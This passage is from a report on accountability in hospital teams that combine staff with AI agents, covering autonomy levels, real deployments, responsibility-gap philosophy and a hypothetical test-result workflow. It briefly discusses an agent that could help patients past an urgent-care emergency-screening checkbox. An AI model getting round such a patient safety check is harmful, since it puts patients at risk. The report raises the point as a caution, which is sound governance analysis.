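# Roles and accountability in clinical operations teams that combine staff and AI agents

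## What is a blended clinical operations team?

In this report, clinical operations means the work that moves patients through care in hospitals and clinics: intake, triage (sorting patients by urgency), scheduling, messages, referrals, documentation and follow-up. Drug companies also use the term for running clinical trials. The volume of work in patient care is large. Duke University's endocrinology division, for example, receives hundreds of messages through its patient portal every week, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. Many are administrative, but they used to go straight to physicians and other prescribing clinicians. The division set up a team of nurses to read the messages first, answer what they could and forward the rest. This reduced the number of messages reaching physicians and moved much of the work to the nurses.

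Hospitals and clinics now give some of these tasks to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out several steps towards a goal and can act in other systems, for example by sending a message or booking a visit. Staff and agents that share the tasks of one workflow form a blended team. The staff approve, correct and supervise the agents' work. When the team's work goes wrong, somebody has to answer for it, but it is often unclear who that should be. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how to allocate accountability when an AI-supported action contributes to patient harm.

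### From recommending to acting alone

Researchers define "agent" differently. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it has at least one of four properties: it works in several steps, with each result shaping the next; it calls on outside tools or databases; it keeps a memory of the task from step to step; or it coordinates several modules with delegated duties. A general-purpose language model that answers a single medical question does not qualify. This definition is broad enough to include a system that only looks things up and never changes anything. The evidence map *AI agents in clinical practice* puts more weight on action. It distinguishes agents, which turn information into actions, from earlier AI tools, which gave the user something to read. Asked for help finding a clinic, an older tool might produce a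 list of contacts, while an agent would find the contacts, call the clinics and check the user's calendar for a free slot.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and argues that developers can choose that extent independently of the agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. In a hospital, then, a person decides whether to drop an approval step, and a better model from the vendor is not in itself a reason to do so.

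*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of autonomy back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues use five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. Three levels are enough for most of clinical operations.

At the lowest level, the agent gathers information and recommends what to do, and a person takes any action that follows. Sentara Health, which runs 12 hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina, has such a tool for its case managers, who plan where patients go after a hospital stay. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* describes how the tool summarises a patient's chart and links its statements to the entries that support them, so the case manager can check them before deciding. By a strict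 definition, the tool is barely an agent, because it changes nothing in any other system.

One level up, the agent prepares a complete action, such as a reply, a booking or a set of orders, and carries it out only after a person approves it. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells software that can look up clinical data and pre-fill order sets, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centres. The software is working at this level if a clinician has to sign those orders before they take effect.

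At the highest level the agent acts alone, and staff see the result afterwards or not at all. Ochsner Health in New Orleans is investing in contact-centre AI agents that complete scheduling tasks and route patients without a person involved at every step, according to its chief operating officer in Becker's Hospital Review's *The new AI blitz for health systems*.

The term "approval" can mislead because autonomy scales use it differently. In the scale that Feng and colleagues propose, an agent with a user at the "approver" level consults that user only when it meets an obstacle or a type of risk specified in advance. Otherwise it goes ahead, which is much closer to acting alone than to acting after approval. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses approval in a stricter sense. At its advisory level, the clinician accepts or rejects the output,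 and the software makes no changes by itself. A hospital that buys an agent "with human approval" should therefore ask how many of the agent's actions a human will see.

The level also applies to the individual action more than to the agent as a whole. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a proposal for kidney care, recommends explicit thresholds for which actions run automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which require escalation to a person with more authority or expertise. One agent can therefore work at all three levels within a few minutes. The paper lists monitoring laboratory values and checking for missing tests among the low-risk tasks that an agent may perform automatically.

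### What health systems use agents for

Most AI agents now used in health systems do administrative work. Executives at four American systems described their agents to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, and the figures are the systems' own. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, supplied the most figures. One of its agents sorts every incoming report of a computer problem. It has handled more than 150,000 reports in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours, or about eight minutes per report if both numbers cover the same period. Another has resolved about 35,000 employee questions to the human resources department, which Intermountain equates with the work of about 40 full-time positions. A third tool compares clinical documentation with each insurer's requirements, and Intermountain credits it with a 50% improvement in outcomes after insurers deny claims.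 Intermountain listed only one use in which agents deal with patients, a call centre where they cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments.

The other three systems were more cautious. Northwestern Medicine, with 11 hospitals in and around Chicago, uses agents for administrative workflows, help with documentation, and coding (the translation of care into billing codes). Eric Shelley, its vice president of information services, said "we're still in the first inning" of high-stakes clinical work. Mass General Brigham has not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona uses agents more directly in patient care, to follow up after discharge and handle testing before surgery. It reports that staff can care for more patients as a result, but it gives no number and has not yet extended the agents beyond the departments that first tried them.

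Shelley says his system started with administrative work because it could tolerate some mistakes there. This reason is sound but incomplete. If an agent sends a computer problem to the wrong team, that team can pass it on and the problem is only delayed, but a patient who gets a wrong message about a blood test may never receive a correction. Xu and colleagues give regulation, privacy and legal accountability as further reasons for slow clinical adoption. Jane Moran, Mass General Brigham's chief information and digital officer, said that governance, security and monitoring have to be in place before tools that can influence care are introduced.

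*How Tampa General Hospital and startup Hyro rolled out AI voice agents* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that many executives see call centres as an easy first test for AI because they are expensive and often short-staffed. Vendors make the same case. When Amazon Web Services announced in November 2026 that its agents could manage incoming patient calls on their own, its director of healthcare AI said at a conference that, according to health systems, up to 60% of calls are routine. Kayser (2026) quotes this vendor's figure in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*.

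Deployments from the second half of 2026 are closer to clinical decisions. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes an agent at Advocate Health that summarises a patient's history, medicines and progress notes for the pharmacists who verify medication orders. At ECU Health in North Carolina, an agent prepares summaries for the nurses who arrange transfers between hospitals. ECU Health says the agent saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and has produced no hallucinations (invented statements) since it went live. HLTH does not explain how anyone checked, so there may be hallucinations that nobody found.

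In November the vendor Luma Health (2026) launched agents that call or text patients to prepare them for procedures such as colonoscopies and pass clinical questions to a nurse. The company reports that half the patients at one customer, Mile Bluff Medical Center, were fully prepared without a phone call from staff.

The Duke Cancer Institute went further in December. It is extending a voice agent for its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina locations, after a pilot that cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026). *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the share fell from 75% to 26%, with a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year. Yesil, a physician, cautions that fewer calls do not show that decisions became safer,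 and that in a patient on chemotherapy, a slight fever that is easily missed in a routine conversation can signal a life-threatening infection. None of these numbers measures how often the agent missed an urgent symptom.

The objection also applies to more routine tasks. Community Health Network ran a small pilot of agents that help people who give up on booking an appointment online. TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?* reports that some people got stuck because they overlooked a box that patients must tick before an urgent care visit to confirm that their symptoms are not an emergency. An agent that helps them past the box is doing scheduling work, but the box is a safety check. Whether a task looks administrative to office staff is a poor guide to what happens to the patient if it goes wrong.

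It is hard to say how far this has spread. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 19% of respondents reported that their organisations had implemented AI agents, 51% that they were pursuing trials, and 1% that they had no plans to use agents. The respondents included insurers and technology firms, and the technology firms were ahead, so the share among hospitals is probably lower. Agents that act alone in clinical care also face opposition. In March 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA, 2026) received a resolution calling on it to draft model legislation that would bar AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care.

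### Responsibility, accountability and the five roles

People use "responsible" and "accountable" almost interchangeably, which causes trouble in a blended team. Responsibility is the duty to do a task, while accountability is the duty to explain and justify the result to someone who can impose consequences, such as an employer, a regulator or a court. For example, a nurse may be responsible for checking an AI agent's drafts, but if the clinic gives her 300 a day, the person who set that number is accountable for it, however diligently she works.

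An agent can take over a task, but nobody can discipline it or make it pay damages, so people remain accountable even for work that no person did. Clinicians seem to recognize the difference between delegating a task and giving up accountability for it. In the interviews reported in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses expected to go from consulting AI tools to delegating parts of a workflow. One nurse thought it would be a relief if a system coordinated the next steps automatically, but still wanted to know what it had been doing.

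Five roles cover the duties that such a team creates for its human members:

- The workflow owner answers for what the workflow is for, how much the agent may do in it and whether it continues.
- The clinical safety lead is the clinician who answers for identifying, judging and reducing the ways the workflow could harm patients.
- The data steward answers for the quality, meaning, permitted use and access rules of the data that the agent reads and writes.
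- The agent operations lead answers for the agent in daily running, which includes its versions, its permissions, monitoring, and pausing or restoring it.
- The frontline reviewer is the clinician or other staff member who checks individual outputs before or after they take effect.

These roles are functions, and few people hold them as job titles. Sentara has a chief health information officer, Intermountain a chief information and digital officer, and Amazon's health business a chief clinical AI officer, but none of these titles shows which of the five duties its holder has. In a large hospital, several people may share one role. In a small clinic, one physician may own the workflow, lead on safety and review the drafts, while the practice manager looks after the data and deals with the vendor about the agent. That is workable, but the physician then judges the quality of her own reviews.

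### An illustrative workflow: abnormal test results

A primary care clinic might use an agent to handle abnormal test results. This example is hypothetical, but products with similar parts exist. Epic has released an assistant for patients, Emmie, that handles scheduling and explains laboratory results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up*. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* mentions inbox tools that route messages, draft replies and, in some configurations, send them.

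Each abnormal result that reaches the clinic opens a task in the electronic record, and the task stays on a shared worklist until somebody closes it. The agent then works through four steps:

1. It reads the result together with the patient's earlier results, medicines and recent notes. If the value is dangerous, it escalates the case to a clinician at once and goes no further.
2. It drafts a message that explains the result to the patient in plain language.
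3. It proposes a follow-up visit, with a type of appointment and a date.
4. It closes the task, and the result drops off the worklist.

A nurse is the frontline reviewer. She sees the draft message and the proposed visit on one screen and can approve, edit or reject them. Once she approves, the agent sends the message, offers the patient the appointment and closes the task without asking again. The agent needs approval for the message and the visit, but not to read information or close the task.

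Suppose a 58-year-old man's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, comes back slightly below normal. A year ago it was well within the normal range, but another laboratory did that test and the agent can't see the result. The agent drafts a message that describes the new result as mildly low and suggests a visit in six weeks. The message seems sensible for a small abnormality, so the nurse approves it. The man never opens it and never books a visit. His haemoglobin has been falling because of slow bleeding in the bowel, and the clinic has no open task to remind anyone to call him.

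Closing the task did the most damage in this case, although it is the most clerical of the four steps. The data steward had a duty related to the missing result, the clinical safety lead should have asked what happens when patients don't reply, and the workflow owner allowed the agent to close tasks before anyone had booked a visit. However, only the nurse is named in the record. Unless the clinic decided beforehand who answers for a closed task, the nurse can end up with the blame, or there can be a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly answer for the harm.

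## How can harm occur with nobody answerable?

In the haemoglobin example, several people acted defensibly, but a man's bleeding still went unnoticed. Philosophers have disagreed for two decades about whether it is fair to blame anyone when a machine did part of the work. The disagreement matters to hospitals because they need to distinguish harms that nobody could have foreseen from harms that somebody should have been assigned to prevent.

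### Blame, knowledge and control

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn can do harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. He holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives, a condition most people would accept. With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who meets this condition. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and whoever operates it as specified accepts responsibility for the result. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is at fault, as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, and society bears the loss.

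Learning machines upset this arrangement because they keep changing after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had altered its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted this wait. The wait isn't a defect in the usual sense, because mistakes are an unavoidable part of learning by trial and error. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machines nobody has enough control to deserve the blame, and he thinks society is unwilling to give those machines up.

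Matthias's medical example is a program that looks for cancer cells in microscope images of lung biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms, which can cause a healthy person great distress. They did the best they could, so it seems unfair to blame them for a false alarm. An expert can't check every diagnosis because the program is for places without one, and Matthias points out that nobody would need it if an expert were available. A clinic with an AI agent has a milder version of this problem. Its nurse can check the agent's drafts, but if she investigates each result as thoroughly as she did before, the agent hardly reduces her work.

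Matthias's argument only partly fits clinical agents. An agent built on a language model doesn't usually retrain itself on the job. Its behaviour changes when the vendor releases a new version or somebody edits its instructions, and people control both. Individual outputs are still hard to predict. In an interview for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), by Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, a professor of medicine described asking a system of several agents which clinical trials a patient was eligible for. The same question about the same patient sometimes produced four trials and sometimes none. Matthias also noted that autonomous agents act out of their makers' sight, so a fault may be discovered only long afterwards. For example, an agent might wrongly close a task in March, and nobody might notice until the patient falls ill in August.

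The weakest step in Matthias's argument is his rejection of statistics as a basis for responsibility. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't help assign responsibility, because it guarantees nothing about a particular ride. But medicine routinely assigns responsibility on this basis. A laboratory director can answer for using a test that misses a known share of cases, although she can't say which cases. Matthias also allows, in a footnote, that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the product without a proper warning. By the same reasoning, someone who could not have foreseen an agent's particular mistake may still have to explain why the agent was free to make it.

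### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps, and that gaps can also occur with software that doesn't learn.

The gap Matthias described is the *culpability gap*, in which a wrong occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. One example is an avoidable crash of a partly automated car. The driver, the carmaker, the software suppliers, the other drivers whose trips provided data and the agencies that set standards may all have contributed, and perhaps none of them could have predicted the result. When everyone has an excuse, victims are less likely to receive compensation, the public may look for a scapegoat, and people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful.

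The *moral accountability gap* occurs when people cannot give one another the reasons they owe for what they do. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system, for example, may be unable to tell a patient how she arrived at the diagnosis because the system has too many parts, its model is opaque, or the developer keeps its workings secret for commercial reasons. In the haemoglobin case, the nurse could say why she approved the message, but probably not why the agent chose a visit in six weeks rather than two.

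A *public accountability gap* opens when public bodies can't explain their decisions to the people they serve. Software tends to move discretion from case workers, whom citizens can question, to programmers and data analysts, whom citizens never meet and who often work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite American states whose contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems that allocate welfare benefits. A public hospital that buys an AI agent could likewise find that its vendor can't or won't explain the agent's failures.

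The *active responsibility gap* exists before anything goes wrong. People who design or use a system may not realise that they have a duty to prevent it from causing harm. Others know their duty but lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. For example, a soldier may understand the law of war but still misuse an AI weapon because of poor training and pressure from superiors. This gap matters most when planning a workflow, because the clinic can still address it.

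### Many hands, and someone to answer to

Organisations had culpability gaps long before AI. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In the haemoglobin case, at least five parties contributed to the harm: the nurse, the workflow owner, the clinical safety lead, the data steward and the vendor, which built an agent that gave no warning of missing results. Each could truthfully say that the harm also required somebody else's mistake.

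Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds a problem of "many things", since several technologies usually contribute as well. Here they include two laboratories' computer systems, the electronic record, the agent and the patient portal. Chains of agents make failures even harder to trace. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, reviewed 21 articles on multi-agent systems and report that an error by one agent can pass through the others until nobody can trace the failure to a single component or person. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that rarely invented facts on their own did so at rates approaching 14% when researchers joined them into a pipeline, because later agents had to work with earlier agents' errors.

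Someone may still be able to answer for the harm. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor answers to a forum. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote him, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A hospital's incident review, a professional regulator or a court can be such a forum.

A hospital can use the definition to check several things. The nurse will certainly appear before the incident review, but the vendor may not be obliged to. A senior manager may attend and explain herself, but if the review has no power over her, it can't impose consequences. And if the clinic kept no record of what the agent had read, the review may be unable to find out.

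Accountability in Bovens's sense also doesn't depend on fault. A workflow owner may have to explain why she let the agent close tasks even if this seemed reasonable at the time, and the reviewers may accept her explanation. A hospital can therefore decide in advance who will have to explain which decision, and to whom, even though it can't decide in advance who will deserve blame for an accident.

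### When blame lands on the nearest person

After an accident, people looking for someone to blame will often find someone, and the blame may be unfair. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

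Tom Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI, taking on liability for the errors of a system they did not design and can't see the workings of. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a double bind in American malpractice law, in which physicians bear responsibility whether they follow a harmful recommendation or ignore a helpful one. There is some evidence that people also take on responsibility informally. Xie and colleagues cite research on teams of people and AI systems in which the people tended to take responsibility for failures, while the system as a whole got credit for successes.

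Clinicians seem to expect this. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. In video interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, the researchers gave a standard description of agentic AI, then asked open questions about work, autonomy and responsibility. They then looked for patterns across the transcripts.

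The physicians and nurses both assumed that they would remain responsible. One physician said he couldn't tell a patient, "The AI did it, not me." The physicians talked mostly about answering for bad outcomes, while the nurses thought more about the work of noticing and correcting mistakes. One nurse remarked that a patient harmed by an AI system would come to the nurses, whoever had made the decision. Several participants expected checking to take up some of the time the agents saved. Another nurse worried that she would never be "done", because the system would keep running after she finished her own work and she would still wonder whether to intervene.

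Mache and colleagues conclude that professionals can't reasonably take full responsibility for actions they cannot observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct afterwards. The nurse in the haemoglobin case could not do at least two of these things. She could not see that a laboratory result was missing, and once she had approved the message she could not stop the agent from closing the task. The interviews are weaker as evidence of what happens in practice, because most participants were describing systems they had never used, the opening description may have shaped their answers, and people interested in digital technology were probably more likely to volunteer.

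Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, introduce or use healthcare AI to find out what they mean by "agentic". The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes each, and the researchers coded the transcripts without a hypothesis fixed in advance. They found no shared meaning. Developers talked about planning, memory and the use of tools. People closer to patients meant something narrower, such as automating a workflow with fixed steps, and some participants dismissed the word as marketing. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, also complain that inconsistent terms obscure what such systems can do.

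The disagreement over words makes it easier to pass responsibility on. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe an "accountability vacuum" in which developers call the product a mere tool, the organisations that deploy it point to the vendor's promises of autonomy, and clinicians remain liable either way. The account is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from interviews and did not investigate any cases of harm. They list only two participants as clinical end users, a nurse practitioner and a medical student, and acknowledge that hospital administrators were poorly represented. Nearly all the participants also said that existing systems work under human oversight. That is already out of date for administrative tasks, since health systems now have agents that reschedule appointments by themselves.

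The two studies show that clinicians expect to take the blame and that other parties have reasons to let them. Neither study measures how often clinicians do take it.

### Does AI create a special gap?

Some philosophers think the problem is overstated. Daniel Tigard argues that technology opens no distinct responsibility gap, because people's ordinary ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with it. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that AI may sometimes leave nobody to blame but say that this is neither new nor necessarily wrong. Society already accepts that bridges occasionally collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions. They would accept AI on similar terms if it reduces the overall risk, keeps the risk to each individual as small as possible, and fails as rarely as the technology allows.

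Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable, but they object that the comparison with bridges assumes what is in dispute. Bridge engineers have settled standards of care, whereas lawyers still debate what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour is hard to foresee and depends on manufacturers, programmers and users together.

*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) defends the sceptical view by appeal to the psychology of blame. Anger at a car that breaks down is misplaced, because a car can't deserve it. The paper argues that a similarly detached attitude is appropriate towards AI systems, and that they therefore don't undermine the practice of holding people responsible. *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that talk of responsibility hides distinctions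 that more precise moral terms would make clear. Hospital policies would benefit from such terms, because "She is responsible for the agent" could mean that she runs it, that she has to explain its results, that she must prevent it from doing harm, or that she is to blame if it does.

The sceptics are right about the haemoglobin case. The agent closed the task because the clinic had allowed it to. The harm was foreseeable, since clinic staff know that some patients don't open their messages, but the clinic had given nobody the job of foreseeing it. Matthias's argument has more force when an agent handles thousands of results correctly and then misreads one for no reason that anybody can discover. Then there may be nobody to blame for the error itself, though somebody can still explain why the agent was working without a second check.

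### What a hospital can close

Organisational design can narrow all four gaps, but it works much better on some than on others.

| Gap | What the hospital can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Give people the job of looking for foreseeable harms, so that fewer of them have a valid excuse | Harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | Record what the agent read and did, who approved it and which rules applied | The model's internal reasoning and the vendor's trade secrets |
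| Public accountability | Require vendors by contract to explain failures, and appoint somebody to answer patients' questions | Failures that the vendor itself can't explain |
| Active responsibility | Assign each duty to a person with the training, authority and time to carry it out | Pressure of work, which can wear down a duty that was realistic at first |

The hospital should not try to close the culpability gap completely. Naming someone in advance to take the blame for harms nobody could have foreseen creates a moral crumple zone. The patient is still owed an explanation, help and perhaps compensation, and the hospital can provide these without finding anyone at fault.

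*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes "shared responsibilization" as a solution for medical AI whose workings are opaque. Sharing responsibility suits a workflow that depends on several people. But unless each person knows which part is theirs, it risks the old problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a harm that nobody can be held answerable for it.

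### Three ways in which a duty can fail

The three cases a team can prevent when planning a workflow are that nobody holds a duty, that several people each leave it to the others, and that the person who holds it lacks the authority, information or time to fulfil it.

Automation can create the first kind by accident. As long as an abnormal result stayed on the clinic's worklist, somebody would eventually notice it and phone the patient. The clinic may never have written down phoning the patient as a duty, because the open task was reminder enough. Once the agent began closing tasks, staff no longer had that reminder and stopped phoning.

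In other places, the workflow is designed without anyone assigned to catch the agent's mistakes. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, discuss software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania and similar settings, where radiologists are scarce. Drawing on published studies and deployment guidance, they say that patients may receive a result that no radiologist or clinical officer has reviewed. If the software misses an active infection, the patient can go home untreated and infect others, and nobody on site was responsible for noticing the error. A team can look for missing duties by asking, for each of the agent's actions, who would notice if it were wrong. If nobody would, the team should assign someone to check that action or remove the agent's permission to take it.

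The second kind is harder to spot because the duty seems well covered. With the missing result from the other laboratory, the data steward may assume that the nurse looks up outside results when she needs them. The nurse may assume that the agent has read everything there is, and the vendor may assume that the clinic has connected every laboratory its patients use. Each assumption is reasonable, but together they mean that nobody looks for the result. Asking each person separately who deals with missing results might reveal the problem, because they will name one another. An organisation chart won't show this. One of them then has to hold the duty, and the others have to know what she needs from them.

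In the third kind of failure, a written policy gives a named person a duty they can't carry out, which can look like good governance. For example, the clinic's policy might make the nurse with 300 drafts a day accountable for the accuracy of every message. In an eight-hour day she has 96 seconds for each, even with no breaks and no other work. She can't see results from the other laboratory or change the rule that lets the agent close tasks. Naming one person can fix the first two kinds of failure, although whether it does in practice needs separate evidence, but here it only makes the nurse easier to blame. Before a hospital gives somebody such a duty, it should check that they can see the necessary information, have time to review it and can stop the agent. If not, the duty belongs with whoever has the power to change those conditions.

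## What does the workflow owner decide?

In the haemoglobin example, the workflow owner could have stopped the agent from closing a task before the patient had booked a visit. The owner is usually a clinician or manager who already runs the service, such as a clinic's medical director, but titles vary. According to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), every AI tool at Duke Health has a "clinical owner". *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for AI in heart medicine, calls for a "clinical service owner".

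At Mass General Brigham, the oncologist leading a research project had many of the workflow owner's duties. *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's agent, which looks for side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors. These cancer drugs help the immune system attack tumours, but they can also make it attack the heart, lungs, liver and other organs. Doctors mostly record the signs in free-text notes, where they are easy to overlook. Every morning the agent reads the latest notes, proposes which patients have a side effect and how severe it is, and shows its evidence to staff, who decide whether it is right. It takes no action in patient care, which puts it at the lowest of the three levels of autonomy.

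The team estimates that more than 80% of its effort went into making the agent work in the hospital and less than 20% into prompts and model development. In the summer of 2025, two of the researchers interviewed 21 clinicians, engineers and managers who had worked on the project, and identified five areas that took up most of the effort: connecting the data, testing, showing that the agent was worth its cost, watching for changes in its behaviour, and governance. The 80% is one team's rough estimate for its own project, and it includes a lot of engineering, such as building data pipelines. But it also includes decisions that a model developer can't make for a hospital, about purpose, acceptable errors and who does what.

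### The problem and the patients

The owner first decides what problem the agent should solve. Clinicians at Mass General Brigham were keen on analysing notes in real time, and the team initially planned to do so. It then reconsidered the purpose, which was to register patients with side effects in a biobank, a store of research samples, within 96 hours. The hospital's research database already took in new notes every 24 to 36 hours, so running the agent once a day was fast enough, and the team avoided building an expensive live feed.

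The clinic with the abnormal test results could have described its problem as the nurses' backlog or as some patients never getting follow-up on those results. An agent that closes tasks would solve the first problem but could make the second worse.

Next, the owner decides which patients the agent covers. The Mass General Brigham agent reads the notes of patients who have had at least one infusion of the drugs in the past 12 months, so staff need another way to find side effects that appear later. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* warns that patients with fragmented care or few tests may look stable to an automated system when they are not. The man with the falling haemoglobin was one of these patients. The owner could have excluded patients who had earlier results at another laboratory or didn't use the portal, and left their results to the nurse. This would have worked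 only if the clinic's data showed who those patients were, so the owner would have needed the data steward's help.

### What the agent may do, and who checks it

The owner then decides, action by action, what the agent may do alone. Danielle Bitterman, who helped lead the Mass General Brigham work, told Walsh in *5 ‘heavy lifts’ of deploying AI agents* that the team defined policies for the agents' actions at the start and keeps logs to check that the agents use only permitted tools and databases. In the results clinic, the policy might let the agent read any record and draft any message, but require approval before it sends one. The agent could close a task only once the patient has booked a visit or spoken to a nurse. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends that agents start with advice and coordination and take on limited autonomous actions as evidence accumulates.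 This is sensible, but the paper is a conceptual proposal and did not test it.

Someone must have time to check every action that needs approval. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the Mass General Brigham agent. With the agent, the median time per note fell 43.5%, from 428 seconds to 242. Even at that pace, one person working eight hours without a break would get through about 119 notes.

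An owner needs a measurement like this before she sets the daily volume. If a careful check of a message about a test result takes three minutes, 300 messages need 15 hours of work, or two nurses. If the clinic has only one, the owner can send fewer patients' results through the agent, or let it act alone where a mistake would do little harm. Either choice may be reasonable, but she has to choose openly. Otherwise the nurse, with 96 seconds per message, will decide for her by checking less carefully. This decision is easy to forget. Gallifant and colleagues' field guide includes a table that assigns 15 decisions about the agent to named roles, and none of them concerns how many hours reviewers get.

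### Conditions for launch

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists what a hospital's oversight body should approve before launch, including the intended use, the eligible patients, prohibited uses, the measures to monitor and the route for reporting incidents. The clinical safety lead contributes the hazard analysis, but much of the rest has to come from the workflow owner, who knows the service.

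The Mass General Brigham team set four minimum standards in advance and compared them with 12 weeks of results on new notes:

| Measure | Minimum for launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of any side effect (F1 score) | At least 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | At least 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Median time to an alert | Under 2 days | 24 hours |
| Share of the agent's labels that reviewers disagree with | Under 10% | 2% |

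An F1 score combines the share of real cases a system finds with the share of its alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A system can score high and still miss a good number of cases. In an earlier test on old notes, the agent scored 0.88 but missed 16% of the side effects.

The team introduced the agent in stages. It first spent about six months labelling old notes by hand to get correct answers to test against. Research coordinators then tried the agent on past cases. Next, the agent ran on new notes for three months, and only the team saw its alerts. The hospital then began to introduce it for registering patients in the biobank.

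The later study by Gallifant and colleagues makes it less clear that the agent is safely above the minimum of 0.75. The agent scored 0.92 on old notes, but in three months of silent use on 884 new notes it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.91 in the table, which is for detecting any side effect, because the lower scores also cover whether the doctor blamed the drug and how certain the doctor was. How the score is defined could therefore decide whether an agent launches.

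The rate of disagreement has a similar problem. Reviewers disagreed with only 2% of the agent's labels, but in the later study its severity grades matched the human reviewer's in 62% of notes. Both figures can be right, because each note has 12 severity grades and a note with even one wrong grade doesn't count as a match. An owner should therefore decide exactly what each measure counts before she sees any results.

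She should not be the only judge of them, either. At Mass General Brigham, the lead oncologist was accountable for the agent's purpose and for comparing it with standard care, but the hospital's AI governance board was accountable for the acceptable error rate and the criteria for going live.

### Measures of success

An agent can pass its launch tests and still not help patients. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes measuring the time between a worrying sign and the clinical response, and counting the cases that the agent should have escalated but did not. In the results clinic, the owner could track the share of patients with an abnormal result who had the right follow-up in time, including those who never opened their message. The number of closed tasks would be a bad measure, because it went up when the agent closed the bleeding man's task.

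The paper also suggests looking at how often clinicians overrule the agent, but an owner can't interpret this rate without other information. A high rate may mean the agent has poor priorities or too much freedom, while a very low rate may mean it only handles cases where it makes no difference, or that nobody is checking.

Savings are just as easy to misread, and an owner who counts only the minutes saved per message will overestimate what the agent is worth. Gallifant and colleagues found that saving 10% of a clinician's time on a task doesn't necessarily cut costs by 10% or let the clinic see more patients. The agent cost only about $2 per 100 notes to run, but each new prompt or model needed fresh testing, which took staff time.

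### Changing, suspending or retiring the agent

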